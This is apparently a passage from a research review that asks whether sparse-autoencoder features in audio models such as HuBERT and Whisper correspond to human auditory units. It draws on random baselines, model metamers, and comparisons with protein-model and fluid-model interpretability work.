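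The wrong features can reconstruct activations well because a large dictionary offers so many directions to choose from. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector. If a program picks ten directions one after another, each time choosing the closest to what remains, the unexplained share is roughly

$$(1 - 0.35^2)^{10} \approx 0.27$$

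Ten random directions can explain about 73 per cent of a vector without any training. In a random dictionary the size of AudioSAE's, with 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions, the best cosine between a direction and an unstructured vector is about 0.135. Fifty directions picked from it would explain about 60 per cent of such a vector.

These results are a warning about the AudioSAE dictionaries, which use the batch rule. Aparin and colleagues chose it over top-k because it gave slightly better reconstruction and sparsity. Singh and colleagues used top-k for MusicGen. But the artificial test was harder in one respect, because its dictionary was 32 times as wide as the activations, while AudioSAE's is 8 times as wide. The test's features were also independent of one another, unlike the properties of real sounds.

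### Random baselines and replies to them

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on real activations from language models. In the partly random version that did best, each feature direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

| Test | Trained SAE | Directions kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
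| Interpretability (accuracy of automatic descriptions) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The constraint is looser than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting point. The activations of the main model had 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These features could therefore learn a good deal. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6, although detection of concepts from single features stayed close to that of the trained SAEs.

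They describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The criticism applies to much of the audio evidence, because a mostly random dictionary might also produce low reconstruction error, features that are easy to name, and vowels that one or two features can identify. Comparing features with independently measured auditory units is a stricter test, but it also needs a mostly random dictionary as a baseline.

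Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied SAEs to untrained language models and got features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Evidently, enough of the text's structure remains in a random network's activations for an SAE to recover it. The same is likely true of audio, because a random layer applied to a spectrogram still responds differently to different frequencies. According to a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the result but thought the automatic labelling method partly explained it.

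Labelling is also central to a defence of SAEs in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). An earlier benchmark had found SAEs much worse than simpler methods at steering language models. With a different way of labelling the features, SAEs performed as well as LoRA, which adjusts a model by training a small number of extra weights. The poor results were therefore partly due to choosing the wrong features. This could easily happen in audio, where automatic labels tend to miss phonetic detail. Successful steering does not prove that a feature is a natural unit, however, and *Steering LLMs?* concludes that SAEs are not the cure-all they once seemed.

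### An audit of seven audio encoders

In audio models, too, features can predict well without being interpretable. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven audio encoders in *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, using SAEs and transcoders that predicted each layer from the one before. The transcoders explained up to 99.8 per cent of the variance in the next layer. Yet in a small Whisper model, none of the sparse connections between layers was specific to a single class of sound. Across all the encoders and layers, a transcoder's accuracy was only weakly related to how class-specific its features were, with a correlation of 0.123, so accuracy accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the variation in specificity.

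In CLAP, about eight SAE features on average carried the evidence for a label, while the speech encoders spread the evidence over larger sets of less specific features. Similarly, Aparin and colleagues needed about 2,000 features to remove information about a speaker's accent from their models, whereas tens of features are often enough to remove a concept from a language model.

CLAP's training on written descriptions probably explains its advantage, since it rewarded the network for representing things that people name. If so, the number of features per label depends on the base model at least as much as on the SAE. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) provides similar evidence without using SAEs. It searched language models that accept audio for small sets of components that could reproduce the models' behaviour. Sets of the same size did this less well for audio than for text, which suggests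 that the models process audio in a more distributed way.

Batra and colleagues also added noise and other distortions to the sounds. Whisper's overall activation vector kept nearly the same direction, but the sparse features that a classifier relied on stopped firing, and its score fell more than that of any other encoder. Suppose an activation vector has length 10, and one feature contributes a component of length 1 at right angles to the rest. Removing that feature leaves a cosine similarity with the original of

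$$\frac{\sqrt{10^2 - 1^2}}{10} \approx 0.995$$

The feature can therefore disappear with almost no effect on the vector's direction. But people can understand speech in moderate noise, so if listeners still hear /b/ in a noisy recording, a feature that matches their /b/ should still fire. A match found only in clean recordings may fail this test.

### Sounds that are equivalent only to the model

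A mismatch may also arise because the base model treats sounds as equivalent that people hear as different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a way to find such sounds. They start with a recording $x$ and some white noise $x'$, and repeatedly adjust the noise to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert A(x') - A(x) \rVert}{\lVert A(x) \rVert}$$

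where $A$ gives the activations at one stage of the network. The result is a model metamer, a new sound that produces almost the same activations as the original.

If two sounds produce identical activations at some stage of the model, every SAE feature at that stage has the same value for both, because the features are computed from those activations. None of these features can then match an auditory unit that responds differently to the two sounds, however good the SAE is.

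Feather and colleagues made metamers for two convolutional networks trained to recognise words from simulated cochlear output. Twenty listeners chose the word they heard from 793 possibilities. They recognised metamers from early stages, but metamers from late stages sounded like noise, and recognition fell almost to chance (1 in 793). The networks still classified these sounds as the original words.

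Neither network was a transformer like HuBERT or Whisper's encoder, so the size of the problem in those models is unknown. Training without labels may not prevent the problem, because self-supervised image networks also had unrecognisable metamers at late stages.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from examples altered slightly to mislead it, made the auditory metamers easier to recognise but did not close the gap. It helped more when the alterations were applied after the simulated cochlea. In an image network, filtering out fine detail before reducing the resolution made metamers from the middle stages much more recognisable. The three codecs that Cosme-Clifford studied lack such a filter, so a mismatch in their features might have the same cause.

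The metamer test also measures something different from brain prediction. Across 17 versions of the auditory networks, the recognisability of a network's metamers did not correlate with how well it predicted fMRI responses in auditory cortex (−0.06). In the speech-selective region, the correlation was 0.58, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A model that predicts the cortex well may therefore still discard differences that matter to listeners.

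A layer can fail the test and still contain features that match hearing. Feather and colleagues point out that hearing uses some time-averaged statistics, even though sounds that match speech only in those statistics are unrecognisable. Similarly, a HuBERT feature for high-frequency energy could match a neuron with the same tuning, although the layer has strange metamers. Passing also shows little by itself, because a network that copied its input would pass.

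Other networks usually fail to recognise a network's metamers too, so many of these equivalences are specific to one model. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), images made to match the late layers of several vision networks at once could look natural and recognisable, unlike images that matched only one. The properties that models share therefore seem closer to human perception, which is a good reason to start with the few features that HuBERT and Whisper have in common.

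The same method could help separate failures of the SAE from failures of the base model. A researcher would make one set of sounds that match a HuBERT layer's full activations and another that match only its SAE features. If listeners recognised the words in the first set but not the second, the SAE would have lost something that the layer preserved. Researchers should also be able to use this method to compare features with brain recordings. *Invariant correlation* introduces a measure of how far responses in human auditory cortex stay the same when a sound changes, and also applies it to responses predicted by STRF models.

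### Proteins and fluids

Features in protein models can also be checked against an independent standard, because biologists have annotated the binding sites and other functional parts of many proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a network that learns from protein sequences, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with up to 143 known biological concepts.

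This is better evidence of agreement than anything yet reported for hearing, but the match is not one-to-one. If both maximum figures come from the same layer, there are about 18 features for each concept. Some may be duplicates, and others may detect narrower versions of the concept that biologists have not named separately. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) object in *ProtSAE* that individual features also often mix several concepts, and they propose guiding the SAE with biological labels during training. That might reduce the mixing, but agreement with the same labels would then be weaker evidence of what the network had learned by itself.

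Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also trained SAEs on protein language models in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. According to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, they used the language model Claude to add labels such as a protein's family and related pathways. These labels can be too broad, as in audio.

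Matches may also fail on new data. One SAE feature from Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, appeared to detect prophages, which are viral sequences inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tested it on a separate set of genomes. In some it fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. The single feature did nearly as well as the classifier, but its prophage label was not reliable for every genome.

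Laboratory experiments are a stricter check than annotations. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined how mutations affect features for functional parts of proteins. Proteins lost more function in experiments when a mutation weakened such a feature at more positions, even though the SAE was not trained on the experimental results. The equivalent in hearing would be to play listeners consonants in noise and check whether they mistake /b/ for /p/ in the recordings where a voicing feature weakens.

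The results in physics are less encouraging. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained an SAE on one layer of Walrus, a network that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. They used enstrophy, a measure of how strongly a fluid swirls, to sort through more than 20,000 features. They then compared which features were active in several versions of a shear flow, where neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. Some groups of features played similar roles across the versions, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond neatly to the standard ways of decomposing a flow.

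Walrus also made mistakes, such as spreading energy too widely or concentrating it too much, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked some of these to changes in feature use. The mismatch may therefore come partly from Walrus. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also mention the SAE and the use of a single layer as possible causes.

Protein annotations mostly describe things that are present or absent at a given position, which suits a dictionary of rarely active features, whereas fluid flows vary continuously. If this difference explains the contrasting results, audio dictionaries should match phonetic features better than frequency or pitch. But two fields are too few to establish such a rule, and the networks and tests differed in many other ways.

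### Could an unmatched feature be a discovery?

Simon and Zou also found coherent protein features that matched no existing annotation. They suggest that some represent unknown motifs, and they used others to fill in annotations missing from databases. Some features help to predict a protein's properties but have no known function, and Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat these as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, SAE features for the heat resistance of small antibodies corresponded to known stabilising parts and to some that nobody had described before. A laboratory can check such candidates by changing those parts and measuring stability.

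The same could happen in hearing, where the list of units is also incomplete. Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues did not report a neural population selective for song until 2022. If someone had found a singing feature in a music model a few years earlier, it would have matched no known unit in the cortex, and calling it an artefact would have been a mistake.

But a wrong dictionary has plenty of unmatched features, and Korznikov and colleagues' mostly random features had convincing descriptions. If every match counts as a success and every mismatch as a discovery, no result can count against the SAE. An unmatched feature therefore needs separate evidence before it counts as a discovery.

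A researcher could first check that a feature recurs in a second training run and in another base model, and that it is missing from an SAE trained on an untrained network. Changing the feature should also affect the base model's output in a predictable way. *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example of such evidence from a network that predicts gene activity. Switching off features specific to a biological context had a large effect on the network, and steering with them closed 11.2 per cent of a gap in its predictions, 4.5 times as much as a random control. The features were also associated with proteins known to control genes in the relevant tissues.

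These checks establish only that a feature is part of the model. To show that it is also part of human hearing, a researcher has to use it to predict something new about listeners. The researcher could make pairs of sounds that differ strongly in the feature but match in loudness, pitch and spectrum, and ask people to tell them apart. If they cannot, the feature is probably specific to the model. If they can, recordings from the cortex could show whether any neurons respond to the same difference.

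Such recordings are scarce, so it makes sense to test a short list of features first. With 100 independent samples, testing only the 180 features that HuBERT and Whisper share in layer 12, instead of all 6,144, would lower the highest correlation expected by chance from about 0.42 to 0.32. However, this would miss any auditory unit that only one of the two models had learned.
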